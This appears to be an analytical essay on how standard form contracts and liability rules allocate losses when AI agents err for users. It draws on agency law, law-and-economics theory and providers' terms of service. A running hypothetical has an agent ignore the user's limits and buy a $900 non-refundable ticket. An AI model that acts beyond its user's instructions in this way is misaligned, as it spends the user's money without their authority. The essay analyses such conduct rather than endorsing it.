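# Standard form contracts as a safeguard for users of AI agents

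## Delegating a task to an AI agent under terms the user did not write

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user, such as buying goods, booking travel or moving files. The company that offers the agent, its provider, writes the terms of use in advance. The user accepts them by opening an account, almost always without reading them. Those terms largely determine who pays when the agent makes a mistake. The law could protect users by setting some of the terms itself, as it already does for insurance policies and bank cards.

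Most people still handle the last step, payment, themselves. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November that some online retailers accept purchases by agents, while others, including Amazon, block them.

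### From answering to acting

A chatbot produces text and the user decides what to do with it, whereas an agent carries out the task itself. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), describes this change as a move from using tools to delegating outcomes, and gives the example of an agent making payments on the user's behalf. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, makes the same distinction between systems that respond to queries and systems that act for people.

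*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law review article that applies the law and economics of human agents to software, describes an AI agent as a language model with planning routines, memory and tools. Planning routines break a large task into smaller ones. Memory holds information the agent will need later, such as a preference for aisle seats. Tools connect the model to websites and other software, and a tool that holds the user's login or card details lets the agent spend money. To book a flight, such an agent would search for fares, compare them, choose one, fill in the passenger's name and pay.

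When a chatbot misreports a fare, the user can still notice the error before paying, but an agent that misreads the fare may pay straight away. Providers differ in whether they require the user to approve a purchase. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025, found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval at checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, went ahead on its own once a task had started. The provider chooses between these designs, which matters when deciding who could have prevented a loss.

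### One purchase and its chain of contracts

Suppose a user pays $20 a month for an agent and asks it to book a refundable flight for under $500. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $900, and the user finds out after any free cancellation period has ended. If the user takes the trip, they have paid at least $400 more than they intended. If they have to cancel, they have no right to a refund and lose the whole $900, which equals 45 months of subscription fees.

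This is an out-of-scope action, one that the user's instructions did not cover or had ruled out. The case is clear because the user stated both limits. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026), an article for the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes a harder case in which the user authorizes travel in general terms and the agent picks a non-refundable fare whose conditions the user never saw.

At least five parties are involved in the $900 purchase: the user, the provider, the developer of the underlying AI model, the seller (here an airline) and the company that issued the user's card. They deal with one another through standard form contracts, which one side drafts in advance and offers to everyone without negotiation.

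| Parties | Usual contract | What it governs in the example |
|---|---|---|
| User and provider | The agent's terms of service | Whether the provider owes anything for the wrong booking |
| Provider and model developer | Terms for business access to the model | Whether the provider can recover its own losses |
| User and airline | Fare conditions | Whether the airline must give a refund |
| User and card issuer | Cardholder agreement | Whether and how the user can dispute the charge |
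| Airline and its payment company | Merchant agreement | Who absorbs the payment if the issuer reverses it |
| Provider and airline | Website terms or a partnership agreement | Whether the agent may book there at all |

The table leaves out the user and the model developer, who often have no contract with each other. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish companies that provide agents from those that provide models, and observe that agent providers mostly buy from model providers or adapt open-source models. Almost every agent that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on a model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. When OpenAI sells an agent that runs on its own model, the agent provider and the model developer are the same firm. Otherwise, the user has to complain to the agent provider, which may not have made the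 part that failed and may not be able to repair it.

The contracts can also conflict. The provider's terms might assume that the agent can shop freely, for instance, while an airline's website forbids automated bookings. Patel points out that the user may deal only with the agent's interface, while the terms that matter most are the merchant's or the payment company's. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an overview of US rules by the law firm Fenwick, lists the user, the developer, the firm offering the agent and the merchant as parties that might be liable for a wrong payment, and finds that current federal and state law does not clearly settle which of them is.

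Three kinds of clause largely determine who bears losses under the contract between user and provider. A disclaimer states that the provider does not promise the service will work. A liability cap limits what the provider owes if it is liable, often to the fees the user recently paid or a small fixed sum. An indemnity requires the user to cover the provider's losses from claims by other people. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compared nine providers' terms for AI coding tools and found all three.

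In the flight example, a valid disclaimer might leave the user with no claim. If the claim survived, a cap set at twelve months' fees would limit it to $240, and the user would bear the other $660 of the lost ticket's price. If the airline brought a claim against the provider over the booking, an indemnity could require the user to cover what the provider owed.

### Four ways for the law to fix a term

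Contract law supplies many terms that the parties leave out. Most are defaults, which apply unless the contract provides otherwise. A default gives little protection against a party that drafts the whole contract, because that party can displace it with one sentence. With a mandated term, the law fixes the content and the parties cannot contract out of it. Lawmakers can mandate terms in four ways, which proposals for AI agents tend not to distinguish clearly.

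The most direct approach is for legislators to prescribe the wording. New York's insurance statute, for example, contains the text of a standard fire policy. A prescribed text for agents might require every provider to include a sentence promising to refund purchases above a price limit the user had set. Users and courts would then see the same words in every contract, and a court's reading of them in one case would help in the next. But legislators would have to describe the product accurately in advance and update the description as the product changed.

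Banning particular clauses requires less foresight. In the UK, a business cannot use its consumer terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. A similar ban might strike out disclaimers of liability for out-of-scope purchases. But removing a clause only restores the rule that would have applied without it. If the ordinary law gave the flight buyer no claim against the provider, deleting the disclaimer would not help.

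A regulator can also approve contracts before companies use them, as US state insurance departments do with many policy forms. Providers would still draft their own terms, and the regulator would read the terms that users do not. But the regulator's staff would need to understand each product and review the terms again whenever a provider revised them.

The fourth route leaves the wording alone and sets a liability rule that no contract can change. For example, US payment law limits what a consumer can lose from an unauthorized transfer (one made without the consumer's authority), and a bank's terms cannot raise that limit. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, Regulation Z, a US rule on consumer credit, also lets a cardholder dispute charges for goods or services not accepted or not delivered as agreed. The issuer investigates and credits the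 account if the dispute holds up, and in practice the merchant takes the loss.

Goodwin notes that large merchants can use their own contracts to shift the risk of disputes over an agent's authority to the platform that handles the agent's payments, while smaller merchants seldom have the leverage. A rule that protects the user in one contract therefore doesn't settle who finally pays, whichever of the four routes it takes. In the flight example, the provider might pay if a big airline sold the ticket, and the seller might pay if it was a small tour operator. The user would be equally safe in both cases, but the provider would have a reason to fix its agent only if it had to pay.

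### Hiring a person and hiring software

People have long delegated tasks to others they could not watch, and the common law governs this through agency law. The person who delegates is the principal, and the person who acts is the agent. Kolt sets out the main rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of the subject. An agent must stay within the authority the principal has granted and interpret instructions reasonably, which sometimes means asking the principal. The agent owes loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit, and must work with the care and competence normal for the job. The agent must also tell the principal any facts the principal would want to know.

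A human travel agent who bought the $900 ticket would have exceeded that authority, and the client could seek compensation. The airline might still be entitled to keep its money. *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood's guide for companies that build buying agents, explains that under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has permission. It also describes ratification, by which a principal approves an unauthorized act afterwards. A client who discovered the mistake and took the flight anyway might weaken the claim for compensation.

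None of this applies neatly to software. Under the *Restatement*, a computer program cannot at present be a legal agent and is an instrument of the person who uses it. Kolt reports that scholars dispute this position, and uses agency law to analyse the problem without arguing that courts should apply it directly. A strict reading of the *Restatement* is harsh on the flight buyer, because the agent's click counts as the buyer's own. Stern and Greenwood suggest that although the software cannot be liable, the company that operates it might count as the user's legal agent and owe the duties above. A court would consider how the user set up the agent and, among other things, the terms the user accepted, so the provider's own drafting could help determine whether it owes those duties.

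Using an AI agent differs from hiring a travel agent at least as much in practice as in law. Someone hiring a travel agent can ask for references, form a view of the person and demand an explanation afterwards. A user of an AI agent normally cannot examine the model or read the hidden instructions that the provider adds to the user's own. The provider can change either one between bookings, so a good experience last month may have been with a different system. A single customer also cannot work out how often the agent gets fares wrong. Someone who books four flights a year would need decades to notice an error rate of one in a hundred, while a provider handling thousands of bookings a day could measure it in an afternoon.

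Published information fills little of the gap. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 23 were fully closed source, 25 had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. These figures come from public documents and correspondence with the companies, so they measure what was disclosed, not whether the agents were safe or had been tested.

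Software is easier to supervise than a person in one respect. Kolt notes that developers can make agents keep detailed records of what they do, and can read the intermediate reasoning steps, though those steps may not reflect how the system reached its decision. This mainly helps whoever holds the records. Unless the provider shares them, the flight buyer sees only a card charge and a ticket, and cannot tell whether the agent misread the fare page or dropped the price limit halfway through the task.

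### Three tests of a fair allocation

Fairness here needs a meaning that can decide cases, and three tests recur in the legal and economic writing on liability.

One approach puts the loss on whoever can best prevent it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that act on other companies' platforms, proposes that responsibility follow the ability to prevent, monitor or control a risk. It assigns out-of-scope actions to the agent's provider and leaves the account holder responsible for actions such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding a required warning. The model does not prove that this is the only defensible rule. Gabison and Xian give a practical reason for looking to providers first, because users may be unable to spot a defect or, if they do spot it, to change how the agent works. They add that a provider can reply that it cannot foresee every use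 customers will make of a general-purpose agent, and that it may resist taking on a risk it cannot measure. That reply has some force for unusual tasks, but much less when the user has typed a price limit into a flight request.

Under the second test, the loss should fall on someone who can bear it. Kolt pairs the ability to prevent harm with the resources to remedy it. Losing $900 can strain a household's budget for the month, but a provider can spread that loss over all its customers: if one booking in a thousand failed this way, 90 cents a booking would cover the full price of every lost ticket. A start-up with little capital, though, might fail if one bad update harmed many users at once. *Delegation Rights* therefore suggests that high-risk providers may need to carry insurance or post a bond.

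The third test is whether the result matches what the user could reasonably expect. Someone who asks a service advertised as able to book travel for a refundable ticket under $500 can expect to get one or to be told that none exists. Small print saying otherwise does little to change that expectation if the user never saw it. Patel observes that courts usually uphold standard online terms because the customer had a chance to read them, and that this reasoning is weaker when the agent, rather than the user, went through the checkout. The argument applies more to the airline's terms than to the provider's, which the user clicked through. Expectations also limit what users can claim. A person who types "get me to Chicago, whatever it takes" has little ground to complain about a $900 fare.

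The tests can identify different parties. A user who forgot to mention refundability could have prevented the mistake with one more word, but might still be the party least able to absorb the loss. If the fault lay in the model, the developer might be best placed to correct it, but the user would expect redress from the provider, which may be the only one of the two companies the user knows by name.

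## Economic theory of who should bear an agent's mistakes

The principle that a loss should fall on whoever can best prevent it comes mainly from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar. According to *The Costs of Accidents: A Reassessment*, before Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase published on the subject around 1960, the only economic question people asked about accidents was how the law should compensate victims. Calabresi asked how to minimize the total cost of accidents, which includes the harm, the cost of preventing it and the cost of running the legal system. On this view, a precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than the harm it prevents, so some accidents are not worth preventing. The party who can prevent a loss for the least money is called the cheapest cost avoider. Making that party pay for the loss gives it a reason to take the precautions that are worth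 their cost and no others.

Courts rarely know what each precaution would have cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) therefore proposes that they ask an easier question, which is who was in the better position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. A court applying this test only has to identify that party, not make the comparison itself. With AI agents, that party will usually be the provider, which can count the errors and change the software, but sometimes the user can prevent a mistake more cheaply.

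### The flight booking in numbers

If the agent buys the wrong ticket in 1% of bookings and the user loses the full $900 each time, the expected loss is $9 a booking. These figures, like the costs in the table, are hypothetical.

| Precaution | Cost per booking | Errors that remain | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| User checks each booking by hand | $5.00 | 0.5% | $4.50 | $9.50 |
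| Provider fixes the software | $2.00 | 0.2% | $1.80 | $3.80 |
| User reads a clear confirmation screen | $0.50 | 0.1% | $0.90 | $1.40 |
| Software fix and screen together | $2.50 | 0.02% | $0.18 | $2.68 |

Checking by hand might mean reading the fare rules on the airline's website after every booking. This takes $5 worth of the user's time but reduces the expected loss by only $4.50, so a rule that put users at fault for skipping it would only encourage wasted effort. The software fix might be a second program that compares each ticket with the instructions before paying. It costs $2 and reduces the expected loss by $7.20. If these were the only two precautions, the provider would clearly be the cheapest cost avoider.

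The confirmation screen can make the user the cheapest cost avoider, but only if the provider builds it. Suppose that before paying, the agent shows "$900, non-refundable" next to "You asked for: refundable, under $500", and that reading this takes attention worth 50 cents to the user. If the screen catches 90% of errors and costs the provider almost nothing per booking, it beats every other option, and adding the software fix would cost $2 to save another 72 cents. The provider has little reason to build the screen if the loss always stays with the user, but it does if it has to cover the loss itself, since the screen would cut its expected payouts from $9 to 90 cents a booking.

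The screen works only if the agent has to stop and wait for an answer. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will work for agents that act at superhuman speed.

### Coase and the case for leaving it to the contract

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase argued that if people can bargain without cost, they will settle on the same precaution whoever the law makes liable. Without the screen, the software fix is worth $7.20 to a user who bears the loss, so the user will pay the provider something over $2 to install it. If the provider bears the loss, it will install the fix to save itself the $7.20. The fix is installed in both cases, and liability changes only who pays whom. In a competitive market, even that difference disappears, because a provider that pays for losses charges more.

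A survey of the theory by two economists, Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, sets out a formal version. Let *x* be the care a firm takes. For each unit sold, *u(x)* is the expected loss left with the buyer, *v(x)* is the firm's expected liability cost and *c(x)* is its production cost, which rises with care. A buyer who knows *u(x)* subtracts it from what they are willing to pay. The firm therefore ends up facing the whole sum, which Daughety and Reinganum call the full marginal cost:

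*FMC(x) = u(x) + v(x) + c(x)*

The firm makes the most profit by choosing the level of care that minimizes this sum, whether it is a monopolist or a competitive firm. If *h(x)* is the expected harm and *k(x)* is each side's expected litigation costs, the sum with no liability is *h(x) + c(x)*. Under strict liability, where the firm pays for harm even if it was careful, the sum is *h(x) + 2k(x) + c(x)*. Both sums count the harm once, but strict liability adds both sides' litigation costs, so in this idealized market the law should leave losses with whoever suffers them.

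The result holds only under demanding conditions. Buyers must be able to see the firm's care before they buy, and a court must be able to verify it afterwards. The firm must not know more than its customers about the risk, either at the time of sale or later. The cost of care must rise in proportion to output. The model also leaves out buyers' dislike of risk, their own carelessness, harm to outsiders and firms that go bankrupt. Nearly all of these assumptions fail for AI agents. Users can see neither the provider's care nor its error records, and most of the cost of a software fix comes from writing it once, so the cost doesn't rise in proportion to output. *Delegation Rights* finds in its own model that providers invest too little in safety when platforms and other people bear part of the harm.

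Bargaining also requires clear legal rights. Gabison and Xian accept that contracts might be the best way to divide risks that providers cannot foresee, but say that legislators and courts must first settle who holds which rights. Nobody can price a waiver of a claim without knowing whether the claim exists, and the law has not yet settled whether one exists for wrong payments by agents.

### Why the market may not supply the fix

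Suppose the user believes that the agent gets one booking in a thousand wrong, when it actually gets one in a hundred wrong. The software fix removes four-fifths of errors, so this user values it at 0.08% of $900, or 72 cents. A provider that installed it and added $2 to its price would look expensive beside a rival that did nothing. Michael Spence analysed this problem in 1977. As Daughety and Reinganum summarize his result, a competitive market without liability supplies the wrong level of care when consumers misjudge safety, while strict liability produces the right level. A liable provider compares the $2 with the $7.20 in expected refunds that the fix avoids, so users' beliefs don't affect its decision.

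Users don't need to know the error rate precisely for the market to work. In the example, anyone who estimates it at more than about 0.28% would find the fix worth buying. A user who has read alarming stories and overestimates the rate at 5% would pay up to $36 for the same fix. But a user who has made twenty bookings without trouble is more likely to guess too low than too high.

Even a user with perfectly accurate beliefs about agents in general might not get the fix. Daughety and Reinganum show that when buyers cannot observe a firm's care, the firm takes the minimum, because the price it can charge depends on how careful buyers think it is, and care they can't see doesn't raise that price. Buyers expect this and pay only for the minimum. In the flight example, a provider could announce the fix, charge for it and not install it, and no customer could tell from their own bookings. Users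 know this and won't pay, although each would be $5.20 better off per booking if an honest provider sold them the fix at cost.

Similarly, a firm that discovers after the sale that its product is dangerous has no incentive to warn customers without liability. Strict liability or a legal duty to warn will induce a warning when the harm is large enough. This matters more for AI agents than for products that stay the same after the sale, because providers keep changing their agents. For example, a provider might discover that a recent update makes its agent misread one airline's fare pages, while customers continue to use the agent to book with that airline.

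Some providers with reliable agents might try to solve these problems by guaranteeing their bookings, and the guarantee would be evidence of quality. Daughety and Reinganum give several reasons to doubt that such promises will be enough. A firm that has promised to pay still gains by resisting claims, so buyers who can't judge the product also can't judge whether the firm will keep its promise. Firms may also compete for low-risk customers by offering a lower price with partial compensation. Albert Choi and Kathryn Spier showed in 2010 that this gives firms too little incentive to be careful. They also showed that full liability that contracts can't waive can correct the problem, though not always if high-risk customers make up a large share of buyers.

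The objection to liability waivers that best fits software applies when a firm chooses one level of care for all its customers. A customer who waives liability pays less, because the price no longer includes litigation costs, but gets the same product as one who doesn't. Each customer therefore does better by waiving, and the firm, expecting this, designs the product for customers who have waived. An agent's software is usually the same for all its users, so a refund right that they could sign away for a discount might disappear even if they would all be better off keeping it. This is a reason to make such a right mandatory rather than a default.

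### Could a few careful readers protect everyone?

Most users never read the terms, but a market can sometimes protect uninformed buyers. The influential article *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) argued that lawmakers should ask whether enough consumers shop around to make sellers compete, rather than whether the typical consumer is well informed. If a seller offers everyone the same deal and can't tell who has compared it with others, it has to satisfy the buyers who have, and the rest benefit too.

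Schwartz and Wilde calculated how many comparers a market needs. Let *m* be the cost of supplying one more unit, *f* the fixed cost per unit at the most efficient output and *P* the highest price buyers would accept. All sellers charge the competitive price if the share of buyers who compare at least two sellers reaches

*1 − f / (P − m)*

In their illustration, a clothes dryer costs $200 to supply, with another $200 in fixed costs, and buyers would pay at most $500. The required share of comparison shoppers is then one third. A shop that gave up on comparison shoppers could charge everyone else $500, but it would sell too few dryers to cover its fixed costs. Surveys from the period found that at least 35% of people buying large appliances visited two or more stores.

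Later writers often treat one third as a rule of thumb, but the figure depends on the numbers in the example. If buyers would pay $700 for the same dryer, the required share rises to 60%. Schwartz and Wilde also cautioned that contract terms are harder to compare than prices, and that many people who shop around on price ignore them. For a clause in obscure language and small print, they would presume that sellers were exploiting buyers if more than a third of the comparison shoppers ignored the terms. Field studies of online shopping have since found that the share of people who open the terms is far smaller than the theory requires.

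Even if enough people read an agent's terms, they would see that a clause leaves wrong bookings with the user but not how often the agent makes them. They couldn't tell whether the clause costs $9 a booking or 90 cents. Schwartz and Wilde acknowledge that their models explain little about products that people buy infrequently and whose quality they learn only by use. People may use an agent often, but its errors are too rare for them to learn much from them.

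The theory also requires readers and non-readers to want similar things, and sellers to treat them alike. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* (2020) points out that a seller adjusts safety to suit the marginal customer, who is undecided about buying. For a booking agent, that customer may be someone who uses it for cheap train tickets and cares little about refunds, while a frequent flyer who would never cancel the subscription has no influence. A provider can also keep a harsh clause and privately refund the few customers who complain loudly, so that their complaints don't help anyone else.

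### What a mandated refund would cost users

If the law required providers to refund out-of-scope purchases, they would pass the cost on to users. With the software fix in place, the provider would spend $2 on prevention and $1.80 on refunds, so the price of a booking would rise by about $3.80 plus the cost of handling claims. Some users who understood the risk would rather take it and pay less. Schwartz and Wilde object to banning harsh terms on this ground, and the objection is serious because a ban takes away a choice that an informed adult might reasonably make.

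But without mandatory refunds, the agent in the example stays unfixed and users bear a $9 loss that they don't notice in the price. Handling claims would have to cost more than $2,600 per wrong booking to cancel the $5.20 saving. False claims would lower that limit to about $236 a claim if ten people who regretted a purchase blamed the agent for every person whose booking it really got wrong, and a contested case could easily cost more than that. The saving also depends on providers not installing the fix anyway. Where competition already makes them install it, mandatory refunds mainly add paperwork.

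Market power weakens the case further. In *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, Polinsky and Rogerson (1982) studied consumers who underestimate losses. In a competitive market, strict liability gave both the best accident rate and the best level of output. A firm with market power already sells too little, and strict liability does not correct this. If the firm's power was large enough, a negligence rule, under which it pays only if it was careless, did better because consumers underestimated the losses left to them and so bought more. In extreme cases, no liability might be preferable to negligence. This result relies on consumers' mistakes to offset market power, but it matters to lawmakers who can't reduce that power. A refund rule also leaves the provider free to overcharge for the refund. In *Consumer Markets for Warranties*, Schwartz and Wilde (1982) suggest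 that excessive prices may often be a worse problem than weak warranty coverage.

Sellers can respond to a ban on one clause by making another one harsher. For example, a provider that had to refund wrong bookings might give users only 24 hours to report them. This is a stronger objection to banning single clauses than to a liability rule that no contract can change, although a provider could undermine that rule too by handling claims slowly. Schwartz and Wilde note that American car makers all used the same standard warranty in the late 1950s, in fine print and legal language, but were competing on coverage a decade later. They argue that this competition might never have started if the state had fixed the terms. The example may apply less well to AI agents, because a car owner knows when the gearbox fails and who made it, while someone with a wrong ticket may not know whether the agent,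 the website or their own instruction was at fault.

Careful users would indeed subsidize careless ones. Suppose half of users write precise instructions and suffer errors in 0.5% of bookings, while the other half write vague ones and suffer errors in 1.5%. After the fix, refunds cost the provider 90 cents per booking for careful users and $2.70 for careless ones. At a single price, each user pays $1.80 toward refunds, so careful users pay a subsidy of 90 cents per booking. Even so, a careful user pays $3.80 in all, less than the expected loss of $4.50 from the unfixed agent. A fixed agent with no refunds would be the best deal for that user, at $2.90, but the market has trouble supplying it.

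Subsidies between cheap and expensive purchases may be harder to defend. At a 0.2% error rate, refunds cost an average of $6 per $3,000 ticket and 60 cents per $300 ticket. With a flat monthly fee, people who buy economy tickets would help pay for refunds on more expensive ones. Providers could avoid this by basing the fee on the ticket price, or the law could limit the refund. Providers could also make cover optional. *Warranty Policy and Extended Service Contracts* works out a menu of warranties for customers with different attitudes to risk, and examines it using data on recent buyers of new cars. However, its model assumes that the product's reliability is known, and users of agents don't know how reliable their agents are.

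Guaranteed refunds could also make users careless. A user who is sure of a refund has less reason to type "refundable, under $500", and no reason to read a confirmation screen, even if reading it takes only 50 cents' worth of attention. If nobody read the screen, the expected loss would go back to $9. Limiting the refund right to limits that the user stated can deal with much of this, because vague instructions then bring less protection.

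It can also leave users with the loss when they approved the agent's action on a screen that clearly showed the mismatch. Reading the screen would then save an informed user $8.10 of expected loss, and even a user who thought the error rate was 0.1% would expect to save 81 cents for 50 cents of effort. A deductible, where the user bears the first part of every loss, is less effective at getting users to read. A $60 deductible is just enough to make an informed user read the screen, but a user who thought the rate was 0.1% would need one of about $556.

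### Whether harsh terms might be efficient

*A theory of the consumer product warranty* (1982), by the American law professor George Priest, proposes that warranties assign each loss solely according to which side can prevent or insure against it more cheaply. Refrigerator warranties, for example, exclude dislodged shelves because an owner can put a shelf back for less than it costs to send a repairer. Manufacturers exclude knock-on losses because these vary widely between customers, and those with little at stake shouldn't have to pay for cover they don't need. On this theory, courts that override such exclusions would increase the number of defects and shorten products' lives.

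Priest tested the theory on 62 warranties from 1974 and concluded that differences in cost explained the variation in terms better than two rival theories did. Coverage was not worse where manufacturers had more market power, which counts against the theory that they used that power to impose bad terms. Terms within an industry also varied more than would be expected if warranties served as signals of quality.

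Whitford (1982), in *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty*, replied that hardly anyone would deny that costs influence warranties. Priest needed the more controversial claim that nothing else does in order to say that courts could only make things worse. Much of Priest's evidence was armchair reasoning about which party could do what more cheaply. For instance, two-thirds of the warranties made the buyer pay to transport a defective product to a service centre. Priest suggested that buyers who lived nearby might prefer to pay for this themselves. Whitford pointed out that the clause would also discourage claims, and that a manufacturer might include it for that reason if few buyers noticed it.

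Priest began by assuming that buyers know how likely a defect is and what it would cost them. Agent users don't know this, but the theory still helps sort clauses. A provider that refuses to cover losses after a user shares a password or knowingly approves the wrong ticket is excluding losses the user could have prevented. The same argument doesn't justify a disclaimer that also covers the agent misreading a fare page, because the user can't easily prevent that mistake.

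### How far the answer depends on the numbers

The screen was the best option in the example because it caught 90% of errors. If it caught fewer than about 72%, the provider should add the software fix, and below about 28% the fix alone would be better. (This assumes the screen catches the same proportion of errors with or without the fix.) Economic theory can't predict how many people will read a screen, or how that number changes when they see ten a day. A provider that escapes liability whenever the user clicks "approve" also has a reason to ask for approval as often as possible.

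Whether liability makes an agent safer also depends on the provider's size. If the fix is really a $2 million project, it costs $2 a booking for a provider that handles a million bookings. For a start-up with 100,000 bookings it costs $20 a booking, far more than the $7.20 it saves, so making the start-up liable would raise its prices without making its agent safer. An article in *Regulation* (2012), the Cato Institute's magazine, argues that liability can discourage new products if courts are harder on unfamiliar risks than on old ones, even when the new product is safer overall. People who book flights by hand also sometimes buy the wrong ticket. If they do so more often than agents do, a rule that drove them away from agents would increase total losses. This danger is greatest for new kinds of task, where providers have no error record to base prices on.

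The error rate will change as models improve. Rizzo, in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, argues that technological change makes it so hard to identify who could avoid a loss at lower cost that courts should stop looking for efficient outcomes. He prefers strict liability because it gives people a predictable rule. One can accept his point about change and still aim for efficiency. If better models brought errors down to 0.1%, the $2 fix would save only 72 cents, and a statute that still required it would waste money on every booking. A provider that was only liable for losses could drop the fix. Below about 0.06%, even the confirmation screen would no longer be worth reading. Nobody should then try to prevent the remaining errors, and the only reason left for a refund would be to spread their cost.

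## What the current terms for AI agents say

Economic theory favours making providers pay for mistakes they can prevent more cheaply than their users can. The large AI companies' US consumer terms instead leave users responsible for the agent's mistakes and limit most claims against the provider to several months' fees or a small fixed sum.

These contracts matter more than usual while the law on agents' mistakes is unsettled. Kim, in *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents*, expects terms of service to be the most common form of AI regulation in the near term, and describes them as private laws that dominant technology companies enact by getting people to click "agree". She says the surveillance economy also grew through such terms, while lawmakers and courts held back for fear of stifling innovation.

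Kim would still let companies set codes of conduct for their products. Her framework separates terms that assert the company's property rights from terms that take away rights the other party already had. A ban on copying the software would belong to the first group and a liability cap to the second. She would apply the property terms when a user is harmed and hold the company strictly liable when an outsider is harmed. The buyer of the $900 ticket is a user, so strict liability would not help them, but the framework seems to leave the provider's liability cap without effect.

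### What researchers found in the contracts

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT from the position of a consumer in the EU. Using 21 documents archived in November 2025, the researchers answered 59 questions about each service's terms, such as whether they promised any level of quality and who was liable for the output. Two people coded each service separately. They disagreed on 86 answers, about a quarter of the total, and one team member with experience of legal terms settled the differences.

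All six companies disclaimed warranties and reserved the right to change the service without notice. None gave a measure of quality that a customer could hold it to. All six made the user solely responsible for what the service produced, and none accepted liability for it. Pandit and colleagues object that the output also depends on the model, the provider's instructions and its filters, none of which the user controls. A user who gets a bad result can only reword the request and try again, which does not reverse a payment the agent has already made.

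The study mainly covered what the services generate, such as text and images, and hardly looked at actions. It also had no comparison group of ordinary websites, so it doesn't show that AI companies write harsher terms than, say, an online travel agency. Pandit and colleagues think it highly likely that warranty disclaimers are widespread. The study does show that AI companies use similar boilerplate for a product whose behaviour customers are much less able to predict.

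Coding tools come closer to delegation, because some of them plan and make changes to software with little supervision. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* reviews 14 documents covering nine such tools, last checked in February 2026. It sorts their clauses by ownership, liability, use of data and whether the wording anticipates automated action. It concludes that the contracts treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, so delegating a task counts as using a tool. The paper suggests dividing responsibility between the stages of a task instead. In the flight example, the user started the task, but the agent chose the fare and paid for it, and nobody checked the result until it was too late.

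Loyal Agents, a project that wants providers to accept duties of loyalty and care toward their users, surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood in April 2026. None expressly denied that the provider was the user's legal agent. The survey classed all four as "implicit risk allocation", meaning that they shift risk to the user without mentioning agency or accepting any duty of loyalty. Paying for a subscription made no material difference.

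Business contracts are more explicit than consumer terms. OpenAI's agreement with business customers describes the two sides as independent contractors and not agents of each other, and xAI's enterprise terms contain a similar clause. A business customer has therefore given up the argument that the provider owes it the duties a human travel agent would owe. A consumer can still make that argument but may not have a good chance of succeeding, having agreed to be responsible for whatever the software does.

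The studies disagree about Google. Pandit and colleagues found that every company except Google offered its service "as is", while Loyal Agents found "as is" wording in Google's terms too. Both used terms dated May 22, 2024, so the likely explanation is that Google publishes different versions for different countries. ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service* (2026), an entry in an automated log of contract changes, supports this. In April 2026 the tracker switched from Google's Cambodian version to its US one, and the logged text changed from a promise of "reasonable skill and care" to a formal disclaimer. If that is right, both studies reported their versions accurately, and general statements about "Google's terms" need to specify the country.

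### Anthropic's clauses, applied to the wrong ticket

The US version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) is a useful example because it explicitly covers agents. It defines "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems. Buying a plane ticket through a website would qualify.

The user is responsible for "all Actions". The clause has no exception for an action that breaks the user's instructions, so on a plain reading, a buyer who typed "refundable, under $500" is responsible even if the agent buys a $900 non-refundable ticket. The user also acknowledges that "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended" and agrees not to rely on them without independent confirmation. That advice makes sense for a draft email but is less useful for a payment, unless the agent pauses before making it.

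Under the disclaimer in its terms, Anthropic provides its services and actions "as is" and at the user's sole risk, with no warranty that they are accurate, reliable or fit for a particular purpose. Without this disclaimer, a user might argue that a service able to book flights comes with an implied promise to book them competently.

Anthropic then excludes liability for all damages, including direct damages, whether the claim is for breach of contract, negligence or anything else. If the clause is enforceable, the buyer cannot recover damages from Anthropic.

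The next paragraph of the contract nevertheless caps liability at $100 or the fees the user paid in the six months before the loss, whichever is greater. At $20 a month, the cap would be $120, leaving $780 of the buyer's $900 loss uncovered. A user who joined three months ago would have paid only $60, so the cap would be $100. The subscription would have to cost $150 a month for the cap to reach $900. The cap applies to all claims combined, so a buyer who had already reached it could recover nothing for a second wrong ticket.

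The terms exclude all liability and also cap it, each only as far as the law allows. If a court refused to enforce the exclusion, Anthropic could still rely on the cap. The buyer therefore can't expect to receive $120, because even then it is the most they could recover if the cap were upheld.

Finally, the user promises to indemnify Anthropic for losses and legal fees arising from the user's access to the services or use of the actions, whether or not the user was at fault. If the airline sued Anthropic because the airline's fare conditions barred automated bookings, Anthropic could ask the buyer to cover the cost. No clause caps what the buyer would owe, although Anthropic's own liability to the buyer is capped at $120.

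### How OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft compare

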